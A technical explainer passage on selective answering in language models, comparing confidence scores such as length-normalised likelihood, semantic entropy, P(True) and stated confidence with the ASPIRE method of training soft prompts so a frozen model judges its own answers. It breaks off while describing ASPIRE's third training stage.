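# Training a frozen language model with soft prompts to judge its own answers, compared with prompting it to do so

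## Choosing which answers to give

Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Selective answering, also called selective prediction, limits the harm by having a system give an answer only when the answer's score is high enough. Otherwise, the system abstains or passes the question to a person. The score can come from the model itself. A developer can ask the model in ordinary words whether its answer is right, or keep the model's weights fixed and train a soft prompt to draw out the same judgement. A soft prompt is a short sequence of learned vectors that enter the model as if they stood for words.

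Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs*, trained a soft prompt for judging a model's own answers and named the method ASPIRE. Their opening example is a question from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, "Which vitamin helps regulate blood clotting?" OPT-2.7B, an open language model with 2.7 billion parameters, answers "Vitamin C". The right answer is vitamin K, and someone who trusted the reply could take the wrong medicine. In *Introducing ASPIRE for selective prediction in LLMs*, Chen and Yoon (2024) want the system to show the wrong answer with a selection score of 0.1 and, because the score is low, add "I don't know!" as a warning. The hard part is getting the system to give a wrong answer such a low score.

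### From token probabilities to an answer

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. From the question and the answer so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of all the results to get probabilities for the next token. Greedy decoding adds the most probable token to the answer, while beam search extends several partial answers and keeps the most probable ones. The process repeats until the answer is complete.

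The result is one probability per token, each conditional on everything before it. Their product is the probability of the whole string:

f(answer | question) = f(token 1 | question) × f(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

This product measures the probability of one exact wording, not the model's confidence that the answer is correct. It shrinks as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a likelihood of 0.73 and a twenty-token answer has a likelihood of 0.12. If the model would express the same fact in several ways, the probability is also split among those wordings. Training doesn't correct for this, because it rewards predicting the next token, not the truth of the finished answer. Chen and Yoon write that language models "lack an intrinsic mechanism" for assigning a confidence score to a response.

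### Threshold, coverage and accuracy

A selective predictor adds a scoring function g and a threshold τ to the model. For a question x, it returns the model's answer unchanged if g(x) ≥ τ and abstains otherwise. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived optimal rules for trading off misclassifications against refusals to classify.

Each threshold gives a coverage, the share of questions that the system answers, and an accuracy at that coverage, the share of those answers that are right. Many papers report the selective risk, which is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a system always abstains, its coverage is zero and, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, its risk is undefined.

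Coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and accuracy on those questions mean little separately. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Out of all questions, the first model answers 0.05% wrongly and 4.95% correctly, while the second answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. These figures don't show which model chooses its questions better, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. A fair comparison has to hold coverage fixed or include all coverage levels.

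### Ten scored answers

Suppose a model has answered ten questions, five of them correctly, and some method has scored each answer. The table ranks the answers by score. Each row gives the coverage and accuracy when the threshold is set at that row's score.

| Rank | Score | Answer | Coverage | Right among those given | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | right | 10% | 1 of 1 | 100% |
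| 2 | 0.90 | right | 20% | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.85 | wrong | 30% | 2 of 3 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.75 | right | 40% | 3 of 4 | 75.0% |
| 5 | 0.70 | right | 50% | 4 of 5 | 80.0% |
| 6 | 0.60 | wrong | 60% | 4 of 6 | 66.7% |
| 7 | 0.50 | right | 70% | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |
| 8 | 0.40 | wrong | 80% | 5 of 8 | 62.5% |
| 9 | 0.30 | wrong | 90% | 5 of 9 | 55.6% |
| 10 | 0.10 | wrong | 100% | 5 of 10 | 50.0% |

With the threshold at 0.70, the system answers half the questions and gets 80% of those right, compared with 50% if it answers everything. AUACC, the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, summarizes the table in one number. For ten answers, it is the average of the last column, 72.8%. A perfect ordering of the same answers would reach 82.3%, and random orderings would average 50%.

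AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how the scores order the answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Five right and five wrong answers form 25 right-wrong pairs. The right answers at ranks 1 and 2 outscore all five wrong ones, those at ranks 4 and 5 outscore four each, and the one at rank 7 outscores three. The total is 21 of 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 84%. AUROC is 100% when every right answer outscores every wrong one, and it averages 50% when the scores are unrelated to correctness.

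If the model improves so that its eighth answer is right, and all ten scores stay the same, accuracy at the three highest coverages rises to 75%, 66.7% and 60%, and AUACC rises from 72.8% to 76.1%. The six right and four wrong answers now form 24 pairs, and the right answer has the higher score in 18 of them, so AUROC falls to 75%. The system as a whole is more useful, but its scores separate right answers from wrong ones less well.

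Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models to answer more accurately and measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is 1 minus AUACC, before and after. AUACC rose in 28 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and score, even though AUROC dropped in many of those 28. So a higher AUACC is evidence of better judgement only when the answers being compared are the same. Chen and colleagues report AUACC to measure selective prediction as a whole and AUROC to measure the quality of the score.

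AUACC also weights confident errors very heavily. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) regard this as a flaw. An error at rank 1 of the table would enter all ten accuracies and lower AUACC by 29.3 points, while an error at rank 10 would lower it by one point. Their alternative divides the errors at each threshold by the number of all questions rather than answered ones, which would reduce the ratio between these two penalties to ten to one. Whether the heavier weighting is a flaw depends on the use, since it suits a system that will answer only its surest questions better than one that will answer nearly all of them. AUROC avoids this weighting but ignores accuracy, so a model that is almost always wrong can still score 100%.

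### Ranking and calibration

The scores need not be probabilities for these measures, since any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the curve and both areas unchanged. Calibration, a separate property, means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the answers given an 80% chance of being right are right.

The usual summary is expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

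ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − mean stated probability in bin|

Suppose again that there are ten answers, five right and five wrong, and a judge gives every right answer 0.95 and every wrong one 0.85. It ranks the answers perfectly, so its AUROC is 100%. But its probabilities are badly off, because the answers it gives an 85% chance of being right are all wrong. With the two groups in separate bins, the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.85, or 45%. Conversely, a judge that gives all ten answers 0.5 has a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 50%, which makes it useless for selection.

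Poor calibration causes harm when someone sets the threshold by reading the score as a probability. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses a payoff in which a right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong answer scores −τ and an abstention scores zero, so answering pays off on average only when the chance of being right exceeds τ. If τ is 0.8 and the threshold is set to match, the judge in the example accepts all ten answers and the system loses 0.3 per question. Raising the threshold to 0.9 admits only the right answers and gains 0.1 per question. Some labelled answers set aside for choosing the threshold are enough to find the better value, without changing the judge.

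Calibration is also awkward to measure for free-text answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, prefer AUROC to the Brier score (the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome) because a language model assigns likelihoods to strings of tokens, and nobody can add up the likelihoods of every way to phrase the correct answer. This problem doesn't affect a judge that returns one probability for the whole answer, so its calibration can be tested in the usual way. Traub and colleagues object to the Brier score because it mixes calibration with ranking, when selection needs only the ranking.

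### Scores that need no self-evaluation

Before asking the model to judge an answer, a developer can score it using the probabilities the model has already computed. The score that needs the least computation is the length-normalised likelihood, which is the likelihood of an n-token answer raised to the power 1/n. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and it is 0.9 for both the three-token and the twenty-token answer from earlier. Perplexity is its reciprocal, so low perplexity means high confidence. The score requires no further generation, and Chen and colleagues count the extra computation as a single pass through the model.

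Normalising by length means assuming that longer answers are no less certain than short ones, and Kuhn and colleagues find little theoretical support for it. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares length-averaged with summed log-likelihoods for the model Qwen-7B on a multiple-choice version of the TruthfulQA benchmark. At 80% coverage, the error rate is 44.4% with the averaged score and 37.5% with the summed score. Likelihood also has a deeper limitation. Chen and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on reference answers makes right answers more likely but does not necessarily make wrong ones unlikely, and some wrong answers keep a high likelihood.

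Predictive entropy considers the spread of answers the model might have given. For a distribution p over possible answers it is

H = −Σ p × ln p

and it is low when the probability sits on one answer and high when many are similarly likely. Since nobody can list all possible answers, researchers estimate it from a sample. Chen and colleagues draw ten extra answers per question and average their length-normalised log-likelihoods. The entropy estimate is the negative of that average, so a higher average means more confidence.

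Semantic entropy counts answers with the same meaning as one answer. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate it with the capital of France. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the answers are instead "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" with the same probabilities, ordinary entropy is still 0.94, although the two Paris answers have a combined probability of 0.9. Semantic entropy adds their probabilities before applying the formula, which gives 0.33.

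To do this automatically, the method samples several answers and passes them in pairs to a smaller language model trained to detect entailment. Two answers go in the same cluster if, given the question, each implies the other. The method then adds up the probabilities within each cluster and computes the entropy over the clusters. Kuhn and colleagues used ten samples per question and report that fewer than twenty are often enough. On TriviaQA, their largest model's ten samples fell into 3.89 distinct meanings on average when its answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) present a later version in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It can use the share of samples in each cluster instead of token probabilities, so it also works on models that provide only text output.

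The extra sampling improves the ranking. Over 30 combinations of task and model, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 79.0% for semantic entropy and 69.1% for entropy over exact wordings. Zhang and colleagues compared semantic entropy, again from ten extra samples, with the average log-probability of the answer's tokens on three models of seven to eight billion parameters. At matched coverage, 84.6% of the answers held back using semantic entropy were wrong, compared with 59.5% of those held back using the average log-probability. Part of that gap may come from the set-up. The models wrote out their reasoning first, and the average covered only the tokens of the final answer, which the reasoning may already have settled.

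Semantic entropy requires eleven generations for each question instead of one. It detects answers that vary from one sample to the next. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, it does not help when a model has learned a mistake and repeats it consistently, and more sampling cannot expose such an error. If OPT-2.7B were to answer "Vitamin C" in all ten samples when the correct answer was a different vitamin, its semantic entropy would be zero and the method would give the wrong answer its highest possible score.

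## Asking a model whether its answer is right

Self-evaluation might catch the consistent mistakes that semantic entropy misses, because judging a finished answer is a different task from producing one. The developer puts a written question after the answer and turns the model's output into a selection score. Doing this with no training and no worked examples in the prompt is called zero-shot self-evaluation.

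### From a written question to a score

Chen and colleagues used the shortest form as a baseline for ASPIRE. They put the words "The answer is" after the model's answer and compare the probabilities of two possible next words:

score = p("correct") ÷ (p("correct") + p("wrong"))

Dividing by the sum of the two words' probabilities removes the effect of the probability given to every other word. If "correct" gets 0.06 and "wrong" gets 0.02, the score is 0.75, even though the model gives 92% of the probability to other words. The score depends only on the difference between the two words' logits, which are their values before exponentiation. A wording that favours "correct" by the same amount for every answer therefore distorts the calibration but doesn't change the ranking.

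Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the model "True" and "False" as lettered options and call the probability it assigns to "True" P(True). They also try showing the model several of its own sampled answers first. Other researchers have the model write its confidence as a number, such as an integer from 0 to 100 in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). The table applies each form to the vitamin question from ASPIRE.

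| Form | Text the model reads | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or wrong | Which vitamin helps regulate blood clotting? Vitamin C. The answer is | p("correct") ÷ (p("correct") + p("wrong")) |
| P(True) | Question: Which vitamin helps regulate blood clotting? Proposed answer: Vitamin C. Is the proposed answer: (A) True (B) False. The proposed answer is: | p(A) ÷ (p(A) + p(B)) |
| P(True) with samples | As above, but with a list before the proposed answer: "Here are some brainstormed ideas: Vitamin C, Vitamin K, Vitamin C, Vitamin D, Vitamin C" | p(A) ÷ (p(A) + p(B)) |
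| Stated confidence | The question and the answer, then: "Please output your confidence as an integer between 0 and 100 inclusive." | the number ÷ 100 |

Stated confidence works with any model that returns text. The other forms require token probabilities, which companies often withhold.

### P(True) and model size

Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Nearly all their experiments used models trained only to predict text, without the further training that turns a model into an assistant. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave the options closely matched how often those options were correct. The researchers then paired each question with its correct answer or a random wrong one and offered "True" and "False" as the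 options. The 52-billion-parameter model was again well calibrated, apart from some overconfidence at probabilities near 0 and 1.

Random wrong options are often easy to reject, but a model's own wrong answers are harder because it already gave them a fair probability when it generated them. Kadavath and colleagues sampled answers to five kinds of task: trivia questions (TriviaQA), filling in a missing word in a passage (Lambada), arithmetic, school maths problems (GSM8k) and writing Python functions (HumanEval). Self-evaluation improved with model size in almost all cases. Answers from the 52-billion-parameter model with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers in general, and this gap was wider than in smaller models. Larger models did better even though their own answers were harder to judge. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones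 when the answers came from small models.

Showing the model five sampled answers helped substantially on trivia, arithmetic and missing words, where answers are short, but less on maths problems and code. The samples give the model some of the information that semantic entropy uses, such as whether "Vitamin K" also came up, but the model has to weigh the alternatives itself.

These results all come from prompts that include examples. Even the evaluations that Kadavath and colleagues call zero-shot use six handwritten examples of answers judged true or false, and the best-calibrated version uses twenty examples from the task itself. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. With the six-example prompt, the largest model gave nearly all its arithmetic answers, right or wrong, a P(True) above 0.5. A higher threshold, chosen with labelled answers, could correct that.

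### P(IK): predicting from the question alone

In the same paper, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before generating one. They added a small output layer that reads the model's internal state at the last token of the question. They fine-tuned this layer together with the rest of the model, so the model was not frozen. To get labels, they sampled 30 answers to each question and checked them. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the training loss for that question was lowest when the model predicted two thirds.

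They trained one 52-billion-parameter classifier on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and Python functions. Neither was trained on GSM8k. The table gives the AUROC for separating questions the model usually answers correctly from the rest.

| Test task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 86.4% | 87.3% |
| Arithmetic | 92.8% | 98.7% |
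| Lambada | 60.6% | 85.3% |
| Python functions | 68.7% | 88.1% |
| GSM8k | 62.4% | 75.2% |

Training on trivia carried over well to arithmetic but only weakly to the other tasks. Calibration degraded more than ranking. On Lambada, the trivia-trained classifier gave low scores to almost every question, and its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. Training on more tasks improved ranking even on GSM8k, but the classifier went from mostly underconfident to overconfident on that task.

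A classifier could do well at this by learning which questions are hard for any model. To test for that, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had learned from different text. On trivia questions that only A answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 46.3% for A and 40.9% for B. On questions that only B answered correctly, it was 40.8% for A and 47.7% for B. Each classifier learned something about its own model, but the differences are small, so general difficulty probably accounts for much of the score. The score for a given question can also change with the prompt. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer.

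P(IK) is the same whether the model answers "Vitamin C" or "Vitamin K", because it does not depend on the answer. A system can use it to decide whether to send a question to a person or a stronger model before any answer exists, but not to reject a particular answer.

### One answer at a time or several together

In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested self-evaluation without worked examples on Google's PaLM-2 Large and OpenAI's GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), both much stronger than the models in the ASPIRE experiments. They sampled four answers to each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. They used a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human ratings to label each answer as truthful or not.

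Their pointwise format resembles P(True). The model reads one answer and chooses "Yes" or "No" on whether it is "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe". The score is the probability of "Yes". In their multi-way format, the model reads all the sampled answers, each labeled with a letter, and an answer's score is the log-probability of its letter.

The multi-way format is good for comparing answers to one question but poor for comparing across questions. If the samples include both "Vitamin K" and "It's vitamin K", the two right answers split the probability and each gets a lower score. If every sample is wrong, the model still has to favour one of them. Ren and colleagues therefore add "None of the above" as an option and use its probability, with the sign reversed, as the confidence score for the best of the sampled answers. They also test a hybrid, which picks an answer by the multi-way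 format and scores it by the pointwise one. When "None of the above" is available, the hybrid subtracts its probability from the score:

score = p("Yes" | question, chosen answer) − p("None of the above" | question, all answers)

The order of the options also affects the multi-way score, though averaging over every order changed its AUROC by only about one point. For each score, the table gives the accuracy of the answers it selects and its AUROC on those answers. The GPT-3 interface returned only the five most likely tokens, so Ren and colleagues could not compute every score for that model.

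| Score | PaLM-2 accuracy | PaLM-2 AUROC | GPT-3 accuracy | GPT-3 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised likelihood | 52.8% | 50.1% | 67.2% | 42.1% |
| Multi-way | 58.3% | 53.2% | 72.2% | 48.0% |
| Multi-way, "None of the above" | 58.1% | 72.6% | – | – |
| Pointwise | 59.1% | 73.8% | 67.8% | 48.5% |
| Pointwise, other answers shown | 59.0% | 68.8% | 68.5% | 51.4% |
| Hybrid | 58.3% | 73.8% | 72.2% | 51.7% |
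| Hybrid, "None of the above" | 58.1% | 75.3% | – | – |

The plain multi-way score and the plain hybrid choose the same answers, so the rise in AUROC from 53.2% to 73.8% on PaLM-2 comes entirely from better scoring. A bare written question clearly worked for PaLM-2. It did not work for GPT-3, whose AUROCs were all close to or below chance even though its answers were more accurate than PaLM-2's.

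Two of Ren and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Kadavath and colleagues. Showing PaLM-2 the other sampled answers lowered the AUROC of its pointwise score by five points. This may be because the questions came from TruthfulQA, where several samples can repeat the same misconception and make it look better supported. Adding a "None of the above" option helped PaLM-2, whereas Kadavath and colleagues found that replacing an answer option with it reduced both accuracy and calibration, because their models chose it too rarely. But Ren and colleagues don't need the model to choose the option, only to give it a higher probability when the sampled answers are wrong, which it can do even if that probability is always too low.

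PaLM-2's success did not extend to summarization. On 1,000 Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, the AUROC of its self-evaluation scores ranged from 46.7% to 55.2%. The labels came from a reward model that predicts human ratings correctly 71% of the time, and such noisy labels bring any score's AUROC closer to 50%. Even so, this paper's evidence for useful zero-shot self-evaluation comes from one model on one benchmark.

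### Why prompting should work, and where it can fail

Prompting can replace training only if the model has information about whether its answers are right, a written question elicits that information, and the output can be used as a score.

There is good evidence that models hold information about whether their answers are right. P(True) separates right from wrong answers in Kadavath and colleagues' larger models, and *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear function of a model's internal activations gives a well-calibrated estimate of its accuracy. But a model that has learned a false claim as fact may hold nothing that marks it as false, and part of the signal may reflect how hard the question is. Both limits apply equally to a trained judge, so they aren't specific weaknesses of prompting.

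It is much less certain that a written question elicits this information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap* also finds that the direction in a model's activations for stated confidence is almost at right angles to the one for accuracy (cosine similarity below 0.04). Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced inflated confidence in two instruction-tuned models to a small set of components in the middle and late layers, and improved calibration by intervening on them. So a model's activations can contain a good estimate of its accuracy even when the number it writes doesn't reflect that estimate. Both papers examined stated confidence, however, and P(True) may follow the internal estimate more closely.

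The evidence on how much wording matters is mixed. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) paraphrased a request for confidence in four ways, and GPT-4o mini's Brier score stayed between about 0.33 and 0.35. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also finds stated confidence fairly stable, though less so in models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Rewording the request for confidence changed it more than rewording the request for an answer did. Moving a prompt to another model can cause larger failures. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to abstain when their confidence fell below a threshold. The prompt used for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. With 13 of the 20 paraphrases they then tried, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions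 at a threshold of 100%. A prompt therefore needs some testing on the model it will be used with, and testing a confidence score requires labelled answers.

Performance depends even more on the model than on the wording of the question. The same pointwise question gave an AUROC of 73.8% on PaLM-2 and 48.5% on GPT-3, and prompting did little better than chance on the OPT and GPT-2 models that Chen and colleagues tested.

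Overconfidence is the main objection to using the output as a score, but how much it matters depends on the form of the question. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that dividing the options' scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities largely fixed this. With only two options, as in P(True), this correction changes the probabilities but not the ranking of the answers, so this kind of overconfidence doesn't affect which answer is selected.

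Stated confidence has a worse problem, because many answers get the same number and no later adjustment of the numbers can rank those answers against each other. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or not. If 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones share the top score, 81% of right-wrong pairs are ties, and the AUROC cannot exceed 50.5% however well the model scores the rest.

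### Announcing payoffs for answering and abstaining

A developer can state the stakes in the prompt, such as a penalty for errors, and let the model decide whether to answer, instead of applying a threshold to its confidence. However, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering as the penalty rose, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to avoid the penalty.

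Zong and colleagues add a reward for abstaining. Under their prompt, I-CALM, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. They also have the model state its confidence between 0 and 1 and give it five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. A model that maximized its points would answer only when its chance of being right, p, was above 0.7, because answering earns p − (1 − p) points on average, which exceeds 0.4 only above that value.

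After each "I don't know", the model also has to give its best guess. This lets Zong and colleagues measure the share of wrong answers the model held back and the share of right answers it gave. Their score, J, is the sum of the two shares minus 1. It is 1 when the model holds back every wrong answer and gives every right one, and 0 when abstention is unrelated to correctness.

They compared I-CALM with a simpler prompt that requests only an answer and a confidence. They set the threshold on that confidence so that both prompts had the same coverage. The table shows the results on the 14,267 questions of PopQA, many of which are about obscure facts.

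| Model | Coverage | Wrong among those given: threshold | Wrong among those given: I-CALM | J: threshold | J: I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 32.3% | 35.5% | 0.482 | 0.444 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 33.0% | 32.2% | 0.328 | 0.380 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 44.7% | 57.1% | 51.5% | 0.275 | 0.490 |

Zong and colleagues report that J improved by 28.7% on average. It fell by 8% on GPT-5 mini but rose by 16% on Gemini and 78% on Llama, so the average is a poor guide to what would happen with another model. The pattern was similar on SimpleQA-Verified, a harder set of factual questions, where J rose from 0.061 to 0.273 on Llama but fell from 0.225 to 0.108 on GPT-5 mini. The model called "GPT-5 mini" may also have been a different one, because the paper's appendix gives its identifier as GPT-5.5.

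Simply allowing the models to say "I don't know" affected them even more unevenly. On PopQA, Gemini answered 70.4% of the questions and got 32.5% of those wrong, almost the same as with I-CALM. GPT-5 mini answered 29.0%, and Llama answered 0.2%.

Zong and colleagues then removed one part of I-CALM at a time on GPT-5 mini. Without the payoffs, coverage rose from 56% to 76% and J fell from 0.44 to 0.33. Without the request for confidence, coverage dropped to 25% and J to 0.30, so the model was withholding many correct answers. Removing the principles lowered J the least, to 0.38. The model did not use the payoffs as a decision rule, however. When the reward for abstaining was raised from 0.2 to 0.8, coverage went from 58.9% to 60.5%. It should have fallen, because the chance of being right required to justify answering rose from 60% to 90%.

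More extreme payoffs also had odd effects. With a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 99.4%, yet it held back 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 48% when the penalty was 1 point. When "I don't know" earned 40 points and a right answer still earned 1, the model should never have answered, but it still gave 68% of its correct answers. A developer therefore cannot set an acceptable error rate by telling the model the matching payoffs. To guarantee a maximum error rate, Zong and colleagues return to a threshold on the model's stated confidence, which they choose using labelled answers.

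## A learned prompt that judges the answer

A developer who prompts a model to judge its own answers still needs labelled answers to test the wording and set the threshold. With more labelled answers, the developer can also train the part of the input that elicits the judgement. ASPIRE does this by using learned vectors in place of a written question about whether the answer is correct.

### Vectors in place of words

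*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced the training method that ASPIRE uses. The method depends on a language model's first step, which replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding, from a table. OPT-2.7B's table has 50,272 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and each row holds 2,560 numbers (Hugging Face, *opt-2.7b / config.json*). A question of n tokens becomes a matrix X with n rows, and all later computation works on these vectors.

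A written prompt adds more rows from the table, whereas prompt tuning adds a matrix P of p rows whose numbers can take any value. The model then processes the joined matrix [P; X], which has p + n rows, as usual.

To find good values for P, the developer needs examples of inputs with the outputs they should produce. For each example, the model computes the probability of the right output, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Backpropagation then works from the output back to the input and calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each number along the way. The calculation passes through all the model's weights, but the training procedure updates only the prompt:

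P ← P − η × (gradient of the loss with respect to P)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. This kind of update doesn't work on a written prompt because there is no small step from one word to another, so a search over wordings has to try each one separately.

Training moves each learned vector to wherever the loss is lower, and nothing in the procedure keeps it close to a row of the table. The 50,272 rows are isolated points in a 2,560-dimensional space, and the network can process any point in that space, including points that match no word.

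Lester and colleagues looked up the tokens nearest to their learned vectors. The tokens nearest to a single vector often had similar meanings, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the prompts made little sense when read as sequences. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) reports soft prompts that performed within 2% of the best prompt even though their nearest words formed a readable but arbitrary text, such as the definition of a contradictory task. So a developer cannot find out what a judging prompt responds to by translating it into words.

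### How far a soft prompt can steer a fixed model

Chen and colleagues reason that if some prompt can get a model to evaluate its answers, training should be able to find it. This is plausible because every written prompt is also a sequence of vectors, so the best soft prompt of a given length must fit the training examples at least as well as the best written prompt of that length. But training may not find the best soft prompt, and a prompt that fits the training examples may do worse on new questions.

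In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks to predict flips of many coins, each with a different random bias. They then tried to adapt the networks to a single coin with a bias of 0.2 by adding a six-element prefix. Because there were only two possible tokens, they could test all 64 ordinary prefixes. None of these did as well as a soft prefix, which made the predictions optimal.

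The limit appeared when the target was an equal mixture of two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. No prefix made the networks' predictions optimal, although changing the weights could. These networks narrow their estimate to a single bias as they see more flips, and no prefix could make them keep two possibilities. Genewein and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which learned prefixes brought out skills that a model already had but did not teach it new ones. If the same holds for judging answers, a soft prompt can draw out information about correctness that a written question does not, but it cannot supply information that the model lacks. A one-layer network trained on coin flips is much simpler than a language model, so the result gives reason to expect this limit in language models but does not demonstrate it.

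Model size also affects how well prompt tuning works. Lester and colleagues tested it on Google's T5 models with SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. It trailed full fine-tuning on smaller models and matched it at 11 billion parameters. Most models needed more than one prompt vector to perform well, but going beyond 20 brought only marginal gains, and the largest model did well with one. The ASPIRE experiments trained prompts for OPT and GPT-2 models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, a range in which prompt tuning still trailed full fine-tuning on T5. They may therefore understate what trained prompts could achieve on larger models, although OPT and GPT-2 have a different architecture from T5.

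In the same experiments, learned prompts outperformed written ones on ordinary tasks. T5-Large with a learned prompt outscored GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model more than 220 times larger, with written instructions and examples. This comparison is between different models as well as different kinds of prompt. When Lester and colleagues gave GPT-3's written prompts to their T5 models, the models scored far below GPT-3 models of similar size.

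Keeping the weights fixed may also help on unfamiliar material, because a short prompt has less room to memorize quirks of the training data. Lester and colleagues trained prompts and whole models on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested them on six other question-answering datasets. The learned prompt beat the fully trained model on four of them, by 12.5 points on textbook questions and by at most 1.2 points on the other three. It lost by 1.2 and 1.8 points on the remaining two. These tests measured question answering, so they don't show that a prompt trained to judge answers would transfer equally well.

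### Training one prompt to answer and another to judge

ASPIRE uses two soft prompts, θp and θs. Chen and colleagues trained them for OPT and GPT-2 models on TriviaQA, SQuAD and CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions about a passage. Training has three stages, and the model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

The first stage trains θp to improve the answers. For a question with embeddings X and a reference answer y, the loss is

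loss = −(1 ÷ |y|) × Σ log f(yⱼ | [θp; X; y₁ … yⱼ₋₁])

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and the sum runs over those tokens. Suppose the model gives the two tokens of "Vitamin K" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The loss is (0.69 + 0.22) ÷ 2, or about 0.46, which is the negative logarithm of the answer's length-normalised likelihood, 0.63. So this stage directly raises the normalised likelihood of reference answers, and ASPIRE later uses the normalised likelihood of the model's own answer as part of its selection score.

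Although the weights don't change, the first prompt changes what the model answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 46.3% | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| GPT2-XL with first prompt | 69.2% | 17.5% | 75.4% |
| OPT-2.7B | 60.7% | 21.4% | 36.0% |
| OPT-2.7B with first prompt | 80.5% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| OPT-30B | 71.1% | 39.4% | 41.4% |

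Training teaches the model to give short answers, which probably explains part of the jump on SQuAD. Grading depends on word overlap with a short reference answer, so a long sentence that contains the right fact can count as wrong. On TriviaQA, where the model has no passage to consult, the same training adds only eight points to OPT-2.7B's accuracy. This fits the view that a soft prompt is better at bringing out existing abilities than at adding knowledge.

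In the second stage, the model uses the first prompt to produce ten likely answers to each training question, and each answer is labeled right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. The wrong answers are the model's own mistakes, the kind the judge will have to detect.

The third stage fixes θp as well and trains only θs. The second prompt goes after a labelled answer Ŷ, and the target for the next word is "correct" or "wrong":

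loss = L(correct) + L(wrong)

L(correct) = average over right answers of −log f("correct" | [θp; X; Ŷ; θs])

L(wrong) = average over wrong answers of −log f("wrong" | [θp; X; Ŷ; θs])

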